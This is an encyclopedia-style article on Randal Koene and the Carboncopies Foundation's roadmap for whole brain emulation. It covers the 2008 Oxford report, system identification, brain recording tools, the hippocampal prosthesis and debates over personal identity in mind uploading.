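# Randal Koene and the Carboncopies Foundation's roadmap for substrate-independent minds

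## From the Oxford workshop to the founding of Carboncopies, 2007 to 2010

Whole brain emulation (WBE) means building a working model of one particular brain that reproduces its cognitive functions by recreating its internal dynamics at some level of detail. For human brains it remains a proposal. Randal Koene, a Dutch neuroscientist and neuroengineer, has argued since the 2000s that WBE is the most practical way to run a human mind on hardware other than a brain. He proposes to use it to move a person's mind to another platform, which is popularly called "mind uploading". The Carboncopies Foundation, which he co-founded in 2010, plans and promotes the work.

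### Emulation, simulation and the connectome

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one computer run another's programs by reproducing what the other machine's processor and memory do, without modelling the electronics underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) apply the term to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the report that followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They distinguish an emulation, which mimics the internal causal process that produces a system's outward results, from a simulation, which mimics the results themselves.

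Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition treats the brain as a system whose state x changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and whose outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, whenever it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Taken literally, this definition is too strict for brains, because even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have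 done.

Koene distinguishes emulation from simulation differently than Sandberg and Bostrom do. Koene (2006), in *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics*, reserved "emulation" for the attempt to match the function of an original, individual brain. He later told Ford (2012), in *SIM, Emulation, Structure & Function*, that a simulation is a general model, an average over many animals or people, while an emulation reconstructs one specific piece of circuitry. A faithful model of a typical mouse brain might get the internal dynamics right without matching the brain of any actual mouse. Sandberg and Bostrom would call that model a "species generic" emulation, but Koene would call it a simulation.

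Reconstructing specific circuitry requires a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Koene complained to Ford that well-funded projects were stretching the word to cover scans of large nerve bundles, which show no individual synapses. The looser usage was not new, though. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report uses "connectome" for the wiring between whole brain regions and cites a 2005 paper for that usage. An emulation also requires much more than a complete connectome. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons in 1986, but Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that detailed measurements of those neurons' electrical behavior were still missing.

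### Koene's route to the subject

Koene writes on his autobiographical page, *hello, world!*, that he decided at 13 to overcome the limits of human cognition by gaining access to its workings. He first studied physics at the University of Amsterdam, then took a master's degree in electrical engineering at Delft University of Technology, where he specialised in information theory. His doctorate in computational neuroscience at McGill University dealt with how the brain selects memories of events and moves them from short-term to long-term storage. He then modelled the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex at Boston University.

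While there, he also led the creation of a neural growth simulator with VU University Amsterdam. *NETMORPH* (2009) describes the program, which grows three-dimensional networks of neurons by modelling each growth cone, the tip of a developing nerve fibre. Each cone lengthens, branches and turns according to probabilities, and synapses form as the neurons grow. The networks have realistic shapes but do not correspond to any particular animal. Koene had already used this growth model in 2006 as his example of a simulation.

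From 2008 to 2010, Koene directed the neuroengineering department at Fatronik-Tecnalia, a private research organisation in Spain. He hoped to develop new neural interfaces there, but the financial crisis changed the job. He then joined Halcyon Molecular, a DNA-sequencing start-up in Silicon Valley.

Several biographies credit Koene with the term "whole brain emulation". The one accompanying an interview by Muehlhauser (2014), *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, says he proposed it in 2000, and the Brain Preservation Foundation says he was the first to propose both the term and the approach. Koene, however, writes that a "small group of early pioneers" introduced the name around 2000. In a mailing-list post of 18 March 2000, *minduploading.org*, den Otter (2000) recommended a website of that name as the repository of the "Whole Brain Emulation research project". The Brain Preservation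 Foundation credits Koene with establishing the site, so the post is consistent with the biographies. But it does not mention him, so it is safest to credit the group.

### The 2007 workshop and the 2008 report

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held its workshop on 26 and 27 May 2007. Koene attended, as did the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorists Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, and Kenneth Hayworth, who worked on automated slicing of brain tissue for electron microscopy. The organisers kept ethics, personal identity and social consequences off the agenda. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom then wrote the report, which they called a first draft, by expanding a white paper that had circulated among the participants.

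Sandberg and Bostrom divide the task into scanning, translation and simulation. To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into thin sections and image each section finely enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. In translation, software would turn the images into a model by correcting distortions, tracing each cell, finding the synapses, identifying cell types and estimating the parameters for each component's behaviour. In simulation, a computer with enough memory and processing power would run the model together with a simulated body and surroundings.

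How much scanning and computing this takes depends on how fine the model must be. The report sets out eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. Level 1 represents thinking as a conventional AI program might, with no neurons at all, and level 11 tracks quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll most participants settled on levels 4 to 6:

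| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | Neurons, their connections, when they fire, and the changing states of their synapses |
| 5, electrophysiology | All of that, plus ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6, metabolome | All of that, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |

They judged that images with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres would suffice for this. Two participants thought that some elements at levels 8 or 9, which cover protein complexes, might be needed at first.

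Stopping at level 6 makes sense only if the brain has what the report calls scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, a simpler description can replace the finer processes without changing the functions that matter. Computers have this property, since a program's logic does not depend on the exact path of each electron, but turbulent fluids do not. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if brains resemble turbulence in this respect, WBE is infeasible. Koene had offered a version of the same assumption as a hypothesis in 2006. He argued that brain function depends on groups of unreliable neurons, so changes to individual elements are harmless as long as the group's response stays within its normal range. Neither text establishes that the assumption holds for brains, and the report proposes to settle the question by emulating small pieces of nervous tissue at several resolutions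 and comparing them with the originals.

The report also defines levels of success. The lowest are inventories and scans. The middle levels are a model that shows generic brain activity such as sleep and waking states, one with the full behaviour of its species, and one that is recognisably a particular individual, with most of that individual's memories and skills. The highest are an emulation that can fill a person's social role, one that has conscious experience, and one that is a continuation of the original person. The report sets aside those last three.

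Koene became a severe critic of the document. He told Muehlhauser in 2014 that the participants broadly agreed it was not a roadmap, because it lacked a concrete plan that would make WBE feasible. It dealt almost exclusively with structural data, meaning the brain's anatomy, and neglected system identification, which is the task of modeling an unknown system from measurements of it. He thought that task also requires functional data, meaning recordings of activity in living brains. He referred Muehlhauser to a 2012 paper he had written on the need for new ways to take measurements inside the living brain, and put wireless implants for such recording at the top of his list of projects to fund.

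The criticism is largely fair, though Sandberg and Bostrom had seen the gap. Their main uncertainties include how much of a neuron's function anyone can deduce from an electron microscope image, and one of their milestones is a demonstration that such deduction works. They favoured scanning preserved tissue because scanning a living brain looked much harder than the "slice-and-dice" methods that already worked on small samples. Koene had similarly written before the workshop that slicing and microscopy probably needed the fewest advances in instruments.

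### An organisation with a goal and no fixed method

Koene and the physicist Suzanne Gildert founded Carboncopies in May 2010. The Kurzweil Library's *Carboncopies: Realistic Routes to Substrate-Independent Minds* (2010) gives the date as 22 May. They set it up to connect specialists who seldom met, including microscopists, makers of neural prostheses and builders of brain-like computer chips. They launched it publicly with a workshop in San Francisco that August. Carboncopies describes itself as an "objective-oriented foundation" that does not advocate any specific method or technology.

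The founders called their objective substrate-independent minds (SIM). A mind is substrate-independent when its functions can run on more than one kind of physical platform, much as portable code runs on different computers. Carboncopies gives two reasons for preferring this term to "uploading". People used "uploading" loosely, sometimes for storing a mind's data and sometimes for running it, and some called the same thing "downloading". The word also described a transfer, while the founders cared about the result, however it was achieved. According to the Kurzweil Library, they also wanted a name that sounded less like science fiction.

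Defining the goal this way made WBE one route among several. The 2010 article refers to "many different approaches" but describes only WBE as a full route and does not list the rest. A year later, Koene's (2011) *Embracing competitive developments* referred to "six known technology paths" and again named only WBE. Material from the period does mention some alternatives. A talk abstract published in July 2010 in Prisco's (2010) *Randal A. Koene on Realistic Routes to Substrate-Independent Minds* places WBE at one end of a spectrum and commercial products for cognitive augmentation at the other. The 2010 article treats neural prostheses as a piecemeal form of the goal, because once a chip takes over the work of a patch of brain tissue, that patch's functions no longer depend on biology. Koene had also discussed swarms of microscopic machines that would enter a living brain and take over from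 its neurons.

He called WBE the "conservative" route because it requires the least theory. A top-down approach would design an efficient artificial version of memory or reasoning directly, and Koene told Ford that nobody understood the higher levels of the mind well enough to attempt it. Neuroscientists had studied neurons and synapses for a century, so copying those was the option left.

### Pattern survival versus gene survival

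Carboncopies referred readers to Koene's essay "Pattern survival versus Gene survival" for the full rationale. His 2011 abstract summarizes the argument.

1. Competition and natural selection operate everywhere and at every scale, so a thinking being lasts only if its system of rewards steers it towards survival.
2. Selection for the survival of genes, in the particular environment of Earth's biosphere, shaped human minds and their rewards. The resulting balance is delicate, and most changes to it would be dangerous.
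3. Over the long run, the intelligent beings that occupy most of the space and time available will be those able to adapt themselves to many environments.
4. People live their lives in their experiences, and what they want is particular future experiences. They therefore have a greater interest in the survival of the patterns of their minds than in the survival of their DNA.
5. So people have reason to seek whatever best preserves those patterns, and that, by Koene's definition, is the pursuit of SIM.

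Koene's answer to the danger in the second premise is to proceed cautiously through WBE. WBE would give access to every operation underlying a mind, so people could try out small, tentative changes.

The third premise is a forecast about which beings will be common, and by itself it gives nobody a reason to become one of them, so the fourth premise has to. The fourth is plausible to a point, since few people would trade their memories for a wider spread of their genes. Carboncopies makes the same appeal more simply, arguing that the mind is the most valuable information a person has, and that the way to protect information is to copy it, back it up and keep moving it to better hardware. But people who want future experiences normally want to have them themselves. If the mind running on the new hardware belongs to somebody else, its experiences do not satisfy that wish, even if the pattern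 is exact.

### Whether the copy is the same person

The main philosophical objection to the goal is that the original person would not survive the procedure. If a technician slices and scans a brain and a computer runs the model, the model wakes up with all of that person's memories, but the objector holds that the person is dead and someone new has inherited them. In 2006, Koene himself asked whether identity survives when doctors revive a patient after minutes of clinical death, whether it would survive a gap of years and the loss of the body, and whether it would then be acceptable to revive several copies at once. He left the answers open and allowed that they might come down to personal choice.

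Nine years later, Koene and Keith Wiley, who later joined the Carboncopies board, published a detailed reply. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) addresses people who would accept having their neurons replaced one at a time by artificial ones but who regard scanning and copying as death. Wiley and Koene stipulate that both procedures work perfectly and end in the same physical object, down to the last atom. They then describe an intermediate procedure in which tiny devices attach themselves to all the neurons, learn how each behaves, and take over all at once. They argue that this procedure differs from scan-and-copy only in physical details that have no bearing on who someone is, such as the distance between the new brain and the old one, and that it differs from gradual replacement in speed. Conscious Entities' *Mind uploading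 does speed matter* (2015) summarises the argument about speed by saying that nobody can see why the surgeon should have to wait a day between neurons, and that anyone who thinks speed matters must hold that identity is lost at some speed between slow and fast.

A critic could answer that survival fades gradually along the range, just as a heap of sand gradually stops being a heap when someone removes the grains one by one. Wiley and Koene are willing to treat identity as a matter of degree, but not survival. They point out that surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and no one describes the patient afterwards as having partly survived. That is a good point about how people talk, but ordinary speech developed without any cases of uploading to describe. Wiley and Koene also accept a larger limit: their argument shows at most that a person survives both procedures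 or neither, so someone who believes that both are fatal can agree with every step.

They also set aside the case in which the scan does no damage and the original person survives. They say the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiments about dividing one brain between two bodies show that duplication leaves the question of identity unresolved rather than settling it in favour of the original. Wiley (2023) later addressed this case in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, arguing against the common view that only the person in the original body carries on the earlier identity. Ulrich, in *Would an Upload Be Me, or Just a Copy*, an opinion piece on the Carboncopies site, suggests that all the copies may have an equal claim because they share one mental history until they branch. Even if that is right, the person in the original body will know that they are still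 going to die, which the backup was supposed to prevent.

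## Koene's engineering programme and academic neuroscience, 2010 to 2017

After founding Carboncopies, Koene spent several years on system identification, which he thought the 2008 report had neglected. He planned the other technologies around the data that system identification needs. By 2013 Carboncopies grouped its work into four areas: mapping the brain's structure to split it into manageable parts, recording activity to learn what each part does, developing models and hardware, and testing the results to correct the plan.

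### System identification

Engineers use system identification on a "black box", a device whose inputs and outputs they can observe but whose workings they do not know. In *Toward Tractable AGI*, Koene (2012) applies it to brain tissue roughly as follows.

1. Choose the behaviour that the model should reproduce, such as recognising an object or storing a memory.
2. Choose the signals to follow. Koene starts with spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. Tissue also responds to temperature, pressure and electromagnetic fields, but most of those signals appear to drown in noise.
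3. Draw a boundary around a piece of tissue and record the signals that enter and leave it, if possible while stimulating the inputs.
4. Find the transfer function, the mathematical rule by which the piece updates its internal state and turns input into output.
5. Compare the rule's predictions with new recordings, and revise the model where they disagree.

Koene told Ford that a model that fails at the last step may be too coarse or may leave out too much of the body, such as the spinal cord or the nerves of the gut. *Fundamentals of Whole Brain Emulation*, another 2012 paper, gives his standard of accuracy. The model must predict how the brain's active states develop, as far as random processes allow.

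An invented example shows why Koene wants recordings as well as a wiring map. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each of which adds 0.6 to a total when it is on, and the neuron fires if the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1, it fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes AND. With a threshold of 0.5, either input is enough, so it computes OR. Recording the neuron's response to each of the four combinations of inputs would show which one it computes, but the map would not, because the wiring and connection strengths are the same in both cases.

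If a black box has ten such inputs and no memory, working out its behaviour by trial can take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, tests. If a structural map shows that the box consists of five separate two-input parts, and an experimenter can observe each part's output, four tests per part are enough, or 20 in total. The difference grows if the box has memory, so that its output also depends on the inputs at the two previous moments. The whole box then has 2³⁰ possible input histories, about a billion, while the five parts have 64 each, or 320 altogether.

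This is why Koene calls it "entirely unfeasible" to treat the whole brain as one black box. He would divide it into neurons, or further into compartments, which are short stretches of fibre that behave like lengths of electrical cable. Dividing the brain this way helps only if the parts can be observed separately. If there are fewer recording sites than parts, several different settings of the hidden parts may fit the same recordings equally well.

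The fourth step also needs a type of equation flexible enough to fit tissue that nobody understands. Koene's example is the Volterra series, which in simplified form is

y = h₀ + Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

Each x is an input at some recent moment and y is the output. The coefficients hᵢ give the effect of each input alone, the coefficients hᵢⱼ give the extra effect of two inputs together, and later terms cover larger combinations. In the invented neuron, AND is x₁x₂ and OR is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so fitting the coefficients to recordings would show which function the neuron computes. The method requires no theory of what the tissue is for, but it needs many coefficients. For 100 recent moments, there are 100 single effects and 4,950 pair effects.

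### The technologies the plan requires

A structural map has to show where each neuron's branches run and where they form synapses. In 2012 Koene thought the best tools for this were electron microscopes, which image preserved tissue at resolutions as fine as 5 nanometres. He singled out the laboratories of Winfried Denk, Jeff Lichtman and Kenneth Hayworth. Anthony Zador, at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, was developing an alternative that would mark both sides of a synapse with unique DNA or RNA sequences, so that sequencing could reveal which neurons connect.

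Images also supply some of the model's parameters. The radius and length of a fibre constrain how it conducts current, and a cell's shape indicates its type and therefore which ion channels it probably has. But Koene acknowledged that many parameters correspond to nothing visible, that systematic measurement errors accumulate, and that some data would probably be unrecoverable. Most of the processes that form memories over time are also invisible in a snapshot. He later suggested to Muehlhauser that laboratories tag proteins and combine electron and light microscopy to identify more components.

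He thought recording was much further behind. *Advances toward substrate-independent minds* (Koene, 2014) reported that he shared a requirement with a group of physicists and neuroscientists working on brain activity mapping: to record from and stimulate every neuron at one-millisecond intervals. For the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain, that means 86 trillion readings a second. Around 2013, electrode arrays could follow about 250 neurons with sub-millisecond timing. Microscopes could follow about 100,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, but each round of measurements took more than a second.

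Koene's 2012 paper discusses several ways to close the gap, all with serious drawbacks:

| Tool | How it would record activity | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Large electrode arrays | Thousands of wired contacts pick up spikes | The wiring disturbs tissue |
| Fluorescent dyes and proteins | Neurons change brightness as their calcium or voltage changes | Covering a whole brain requires viewing ports and inserted microscopes |
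| Molecular "ticker tape" | Activity alters the error rate of DNA copying inside each neuron, leaving a record to sequence later | Extracting the DNA destroys the tissue needed for a structural map |
| Wireless microprobes | Tiny free-floating devices transmit readings | Power, data transmission and keeping track of each probe's position |

He favoured the microprobes, partly because they can stay in the tissue while a microscope scans it, which lets researchers match activity to structure. One design was "neural dust" from the University of California, Berkeley, which communicates by ultrasound. In his 2014 talk, Koene described a prototype about 100 micrometres across and a plan to reach 10 to 20 micrometres in the third year of development. Emulation would need probes smaller than 10 micrometres. He was also promoting a company, NeuraLink Co, to turn such devices into a commercial platform,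 so he had a business interest in the technology he favoured. Shrinking the probes took longer than he hoped. *Wireless Recording in the Peripheral Nervous System with Ultrasonic Neural Dust* (Seo, Maharbiz and colleagues, 2016) reported the first neural dust recordings from live rats, taken from a nerve and a muscle in the leg with devices about three millimetres long.

Model building combines the two kinds of data. Software has to trace cells in the images, estimate their parameters and then adjust those estimates until each part behaves sensibly alone and with its neighbours. Koene proposed checking a large model by computing the MRI scan it would produce and comparing that with a real one. MRI is too coarse for tuning individual neurons, so a match would be only a weak test. He put more trust in small systems, where a team could complete the whole process and learn which difficulties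 are serious. He also suggested growing virtual tissue in NETMORPH and trying to reconstruct it, because the experimenter would already know the tissue's structure and functions. Carboncopies later developed this idea into synthetic test brains.

Koene preferred the fruit fly to *C. elegans* as a small system to emulate. *C. elegans* has the advantage of a complete wiring diagram, but he told Muehlhauser that its neurons do not spike and that each of the 302 does a sophisticated job of its own, so emulating them would be more like emulating 302 different brain regions. (Biologists have since found a few that do spike.) The fruit fly sees and walks on legs, so its brain has to do work more like that of a mammal's brain.

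The last requirement is hardware. Carboncopies cited a model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich with 100 billion neurons and a quadrillion synapses, which took 50 days to compute one second of activity, about four million times slower than real time. The model's synapses were generated by a program, not copied from a brain. Koene hoped for chips built more like neural tissue, such as those from SyNAPSE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. But he worried less about hardware than about any other part of the plan because, he argued, engineers could design efficient processors only after system identification had shown which functions the brain uses most.

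### The hippocampal prosthesis

Koene's main evidence that system identification works on brains is a memory device that Theodore Berger, Dong Song and colleagues developed at the University of Southern California with collaborators at Wake Forest University. In a healthy hippocampus, a region called CA3 sends spikes to the neighbouring region CA1 as a new memory forms. The researchers record from both regions during a memory task and fit a Volterra-type model that predicts CA1's spikes from CA3's. They then stimulate CA1 electrically in the pattern the model predicts.

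In *A Cortical Neural Prosthesis for Restoring and Enhancing Memory* (2011), Berger, Hampson and colleagues tested the prosthesis on rats that had to remember which of two levers they had pressed and then choose the other. A drug that blocked synaptic transmission in the hippocampus made the rats worse at this, and stimulation from the prosthesis restored their performance. The stimulation also improved the performance of rats that had not received the drug. The following year the group reported similar results from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

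In a 2014 talk, Koene forecast human trials within two to three years, which was close. In *Developing a Hippocampal Neural Prosthetic to Facilitate Human Memory Encoding and Recall* (2018), Hampson, Song and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. Stimulation based on each patient's own model while the patient studied an image improved short-term memory for the images by 37% and later recognition by about 35%.

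These results are good evidence that a model fitted only to spikes can capture something the hippocampus uses, in both rats and humans, without anyone first working out what the spikes mean. They support much less than the claim on Koene's slides that "The prosthetic works better than the original!" The experiments compared a hippocampus aided by the device with an unaided one, and nobody removed the tissue to test the device alone. The electrodes also reached only a small sample of the region's neurons, and the researchers fitted the models to particular memory tasks. A model could improve scores on a picture test and still get most of the region's activity wrong.

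Koene nevertheless proposed to reach WBE by this route, one prosthesis at a time. His sequence begins with the hippocampus, continues with small animal brains and with prostheses for the retina and cerebellum, and then uses better neural interfaces to replace any part of the brain. In a December 2011 interview with the podcaster Nikola Danaylov, summarised on a page titled *SIM video podcast interview with Dr. Randal A. Koene*, he argued that piecewise replacement is more reliable than a single scan and reconstruction because engineers can check and correct each step against the living brain.

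### Common tools, different goals

Much of the work in Koene's plan was already under way in university laboratories. In 2011, Briggman and colleagues published a study of the retina, and Bock and colleagues published one of the visual cortex. Both teams recorded neurons' responses in living tissue and then traced the same neurons' connections with an electron microscope. Koene described the studies to Ford as "really a proof of concept of Whole Brain Emulation". They showed that researchers can study structure and function in the same sample, which his plan depends on, but neither team produced a running model of the circuit it had mapped.

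The teams also had a different aim. A neuroscientist who maps one mouse's retina generally uses that mouse as a sample to learn how retinas detect motion. The goal of Koene's programme is to emulate an individual brain, and general knowledge about neurons is useful for filling in whatever the measurements miss. He told Danaylov that a team could build an emulation without fully understanding the brain, then use it as a virtual laboratory to work towards that understanding.

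Koene also measured progress differently from academic neuroscientists. An academic group can finish a project by answering its question, even if the answer brings no one closer to a complete model. Koene measured progress by how far existing tools fell short of the roadmap's requirements, and he saw Carboncopies' job as finding the gaps and persuading people to fill them. Carboncopies says it noticed that the neural dust group at Berkeley had the same aims as groups at Harvard and MIT, introduced each side to the other's ideas, and so sped up a joint paper on recording from every neuron. The foundation is the only source for its role in this, and laboratories working on the same problem might well have found each other without help.

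Governments and universities pay for neuroscience mainly to gain knowledge and treat disease. The US government's BRAIN Initiative, which began in 2013, supported the recording tools that Koene wanted, but its purpose was to understand the brain and its disorders. Carboncopies relied on sponsors, and Koene expected medicine to pay for much of the rest. His slides suggest that makers of deep-brain stimulators and cochlear implants would adopt the new interfaces and do "the heavy lifting" of getting them to patients. He was also science director of the 2045 Initiative, founded by the Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov to pursue life extension through artificial bodies and brains. Carboncopies helped to recruit speakers, including the Berkeley, Harvard and MIT researchers, for the 2045 Initiative's 2013 congress in New York, Global Future 2045, which was mostly outreach.

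Koene differs most from academic neuroscientists over what counts as success. They usually want an explanation, while he wants a model that gives the right outputs. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed that a model can give the right outputs without yielding an explanation. Kording had also proposed the molecular ticker tape, so he was not sceptical of large-scale recording. He and Jonas ran three video games on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers with 3,510 transistors. They then applied the usual methods of neuroscience, using complete data of a kind that no brain researcher has. They disabled transistors one at a time, as if studying brain damage, and found some that were essential to only one game. A researcher might wrongly conclude that one of these was a "Donkey Kong transistor", when it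 actually performed a simple operation that the game happened to need. Other analyses, of correlations between transistors and of the chip's overall activity, found patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

This lends some support to Koene's approach. Enthusiasts had built the simulation by photographing the chip through a microscope, tracing its circuits and running the result, which is very close to what WBE proposes for brains. The simulation played the games correctly, although Jonas and Kording's analyses could not explain how. But the builders already knew how a transistor behaves, so they could work out nearly everything else from the wiring. Neurons differ from one another in ways that a map does not show, as the AND and OR example illustrates, and the simulation's success does not show how to capture those differences.

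Koene claimed in 2014 that emulation had gone from "unmentionable" in academia to an "accepted goal" in ten years. That overstated the change, since researchers could accept the tools without accepting the goal. But some leading connectomics researchers have since moved towards his test of success. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) propose a new definition of "understanding" the brain, based on function, and expect AI to make predictive models of neural circuits possible. They also want to use wiring maps to find signs of neurological and psychiatric disease, a more conventional reason for mapping the brain.

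### How much detail is enough

Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, raised the most common scientific objection in a 2015 *New York Times* article, *Will You Ever Be Able to Upload Your Brain?* He argued that a connectome would not be enough because the strength and behaviour of each synapse depend on complicated molecular machinery, and nobody knows how much of that machinery a reconstruction would have to include. If it would have to include most of it, mapping connections and recording spikes will not produce an emulation, however good the tools become.

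Koene agreed that the answer was unknown. He told Ford that every neuron probably matters but that clusters of neurons might work as single units, and that a model might be able to represent all the synapses between two neurons as one connection. Two years later he told Muehlhauser that his "hunch" was that most of the model would work at one level but some places would need finer detail, for example to distinguish types of synaptic receptor. He thought it unlikely that anyone would have to map every protein in a whole brain. Laboratories could study the molecules in representative samples and use what they learned to interpret coarser measurements everywhere else.

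All this depends on scale separation, as the plan in the 2008 report did. Asked whether he accepted that assumption, Koene answered "Yes-ish". He argued that brain regions have to communicate reliably even though their components are noisy. Neurons fire in bursts, large groups of them carry the same information, and rhythms coordinate their timing, all of which makes the brain more predictable. He reasoned that a system that has so many ways to suppress small disturbances probably does not depend on their exact details.

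Koene gave much the same reply to the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, who had said that the most important features of consciousness result from "unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells", so no computer could reproduce them. Koene answered that Nicolelis had offered no evidence that the interactions must take place among biological cells, and that anyone who insists on atomic precision would also have to deny that a PC can emulate a Mac. This reply works against Nicolelis because computers model nonlinear systems all the time, and unpredictability rules out an emulation only if it has to follow the original's exact future, which even a second run of the same brain would not do.

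It works less well against Miller. The comparison with a Mac assumes that brains, like computers, have a level below which the details don't matter, and that is the point in dispute. The forum post *Is the mind a program?* gives a reason to doubt this. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines, but a brain only has to run one mind, so there was no selection pressure to keep the two apart. Koene's point about noise is a partial answer, because a brain has to keep working while its cells fluctuate and die, and that could produce some separation even without a need for portability. But tolerating random disturbances is different from tolerating the permanent removal of a process. A brain may tolerate small fluctuations in a chemical that controls learning, but a model that leaves the chemical out may still fail.

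Koene's own papers partly support Miller. In his 2012 paper, he notes that long-term learning changes the brain through a cascade of mechanisms. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) includes ion concentrations, receptor densities and phosphorylation patterns (chemical changes to proteins) in its description of a brain's state. A spiking model that omits some of these might predict an animal's next few seconds very well but fail to learn as the animal does over the following month.

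Koene proposed to settle the question of scale separation by experiment, starting with a simple model and adding detail wherever its predictions fail. This approach is reasonable, but it first requires deciding how large a failure is acceptable and how long to watch for one. Around 2013 Carboncopies was still asking outside researchers to propose experiments that would determine how far an emulated mind could deviate from its expected state, and how that limit should guide data collection.

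## Revising the roadmap and estimating the date, 2018 to 2026

Carboncopies wanted to replace the 2008 report long before it made a sustained attempt. According to an old page on Carboncopies' *activities*, the group expected an updated roadmap, with a visualisation, around December 2013 or January 2014. It tried again on 28 January 2018, at a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area. Wiley (2018) reports in *Transcending Biology* that Koene launched a review of the technical literature there, aiming to maintain a "living roadmap" of projects and progress.

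### The workshops and the unfinished roadmap

Most of the speakers in January 2018 worked on preserving or scanning brains. Hayworth described a prize that his Brain Preservation Foundation had awarded in 2016 for preserving a whole rabbit brain, a result that judges verified with an electron microscope. Shawn Mikula, of Japan's National Institute for Physiological Sciences, had sliced and imaged a mouse brain and hoped to cut the time this takes from years to weeks. Zador's DNA barcodes could now trace where neurons send their fibres across the brain, but only early work had used them to identify which synapses the neurons form. Wiley concluded that WBE was "practically destined to come to fruition" given enough interest, funding and commitment. The talks support the narrower conclusion that preservation and scanning were improving quickly. Only Berger presented a working model of brain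 tissue, the hippocampal prosthesis.

The Carboncopies Foundation's *Research* page describes a plan in two stages. Volunteers, most of them students, would first write encyclopedia-style reviews of each relevant field. With advice from outside researchers, they would then write the roadmap, setting out goals, uncertainties and next steps. In 2019 the foundation began a series of online workshops called "Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation". Its *Oxford Roadmap Review* (2019) says that the foundation planned the update with the Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed.

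The foundation's pages differ on when the series began. The announcement and Carboncopies Foundation's *Events* list both give 1 June 2019, while Koene (2019) gives 16 June in *Where We Go From Here*, an essay he wrote that summer. The first date is more likely because it appears on two pages, but a late postponement would explain the difference.

The panel at that first session gave top priority to building working models from the data that laboratories extract, and to validating those models against better success criteria. Hayworth added that the field needed proof-of-concept studies, and that prominent neuroscientists should take responsibility for where their research leads. Part 2, on 21 September 2019, covered how to get from brain data to a running emulation. Part 3, in December, dealt with consciousness, and Part 4, in March 2020, with personal identity. The organisers of the 2007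 workshop had kept both subjects off the agenda. Part 6, in December 2020, returned to the technical problem of selecting, fitting and validating a model for a particular patient (the events list has no Part 5). A further workshop in June 2021 covered whether *C. elegans* could be the first animal emulated, and included arguments that it is a poor precursor to work on human brains.

The workshops have not yet produced a complete roadmap. In July 2026 the Carboncopies Foundation site listed articles on fidelity and microscopy as published, one on philosophy and ethics as a pre-print, and articles on the inverse problem and proof-of-concept systems as upcoming. The inverse problem is essentially system identification and corresponds to the first of the two tasks that the 2019 panel chose. According to the text already on the foundation's *Inverse Problem* page, the formal problem has received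 little attention in the literature.

The Carboncopies Foundation's *Visualization Tool* page also describes an online chart of the main milestones and possible alternative paths. According to its *About* page, the group holds workshops, posts draft sections for public comment and publishes some of them in journals. This lets the group revise one part without waiting for the others, but it also means that, eight years after the announcement, there is no single document whose milestones and dates an outsider could check. Another team finished a general survey of the field first, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

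### Engineering problems and scientific problems

In his 2019 essay introducing Part 2, Koene separated the work that people already knew how to do from the work that still required discovering a method.

He considered two parts, preservation and electron microscopy, to be mostly engineering. He called preservation "scientifically a solved matter" because of aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes brain tissue chemically and then stores it at low temperature. Making the technique reliable for human-sized brains would take work, but he expected almost predictable progress. In electron microscopy, microscopes with many beams and others that shave tissue away with ions were multiplying the volume a laboratory could scan, though some questions remained about how to label and identify what the images show.

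Koene called recording from living brains "a little murkier". Several large programmes were funding it, but he could not say which technology would prevail or how far it would get, and he wanted the roadmap to suggest several routes. Building models was the least settled. He pointed out that the hippocampal prosthesis had been possible because that region's structure is relatively simple and well understood, and that researchers had managed something similar only in the retina. For most of the brain, nobody had both a wiring diagram and recordings of activity.

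A forecaster can estimate when an engineering problem will be solved by measuring how fast capacity is growing and extrapolating. Unsolved scientific problems have no such trend, so their solutions are the hardest parts of the plan to predict. The date of a human emulation depends most on when those problems are solved.

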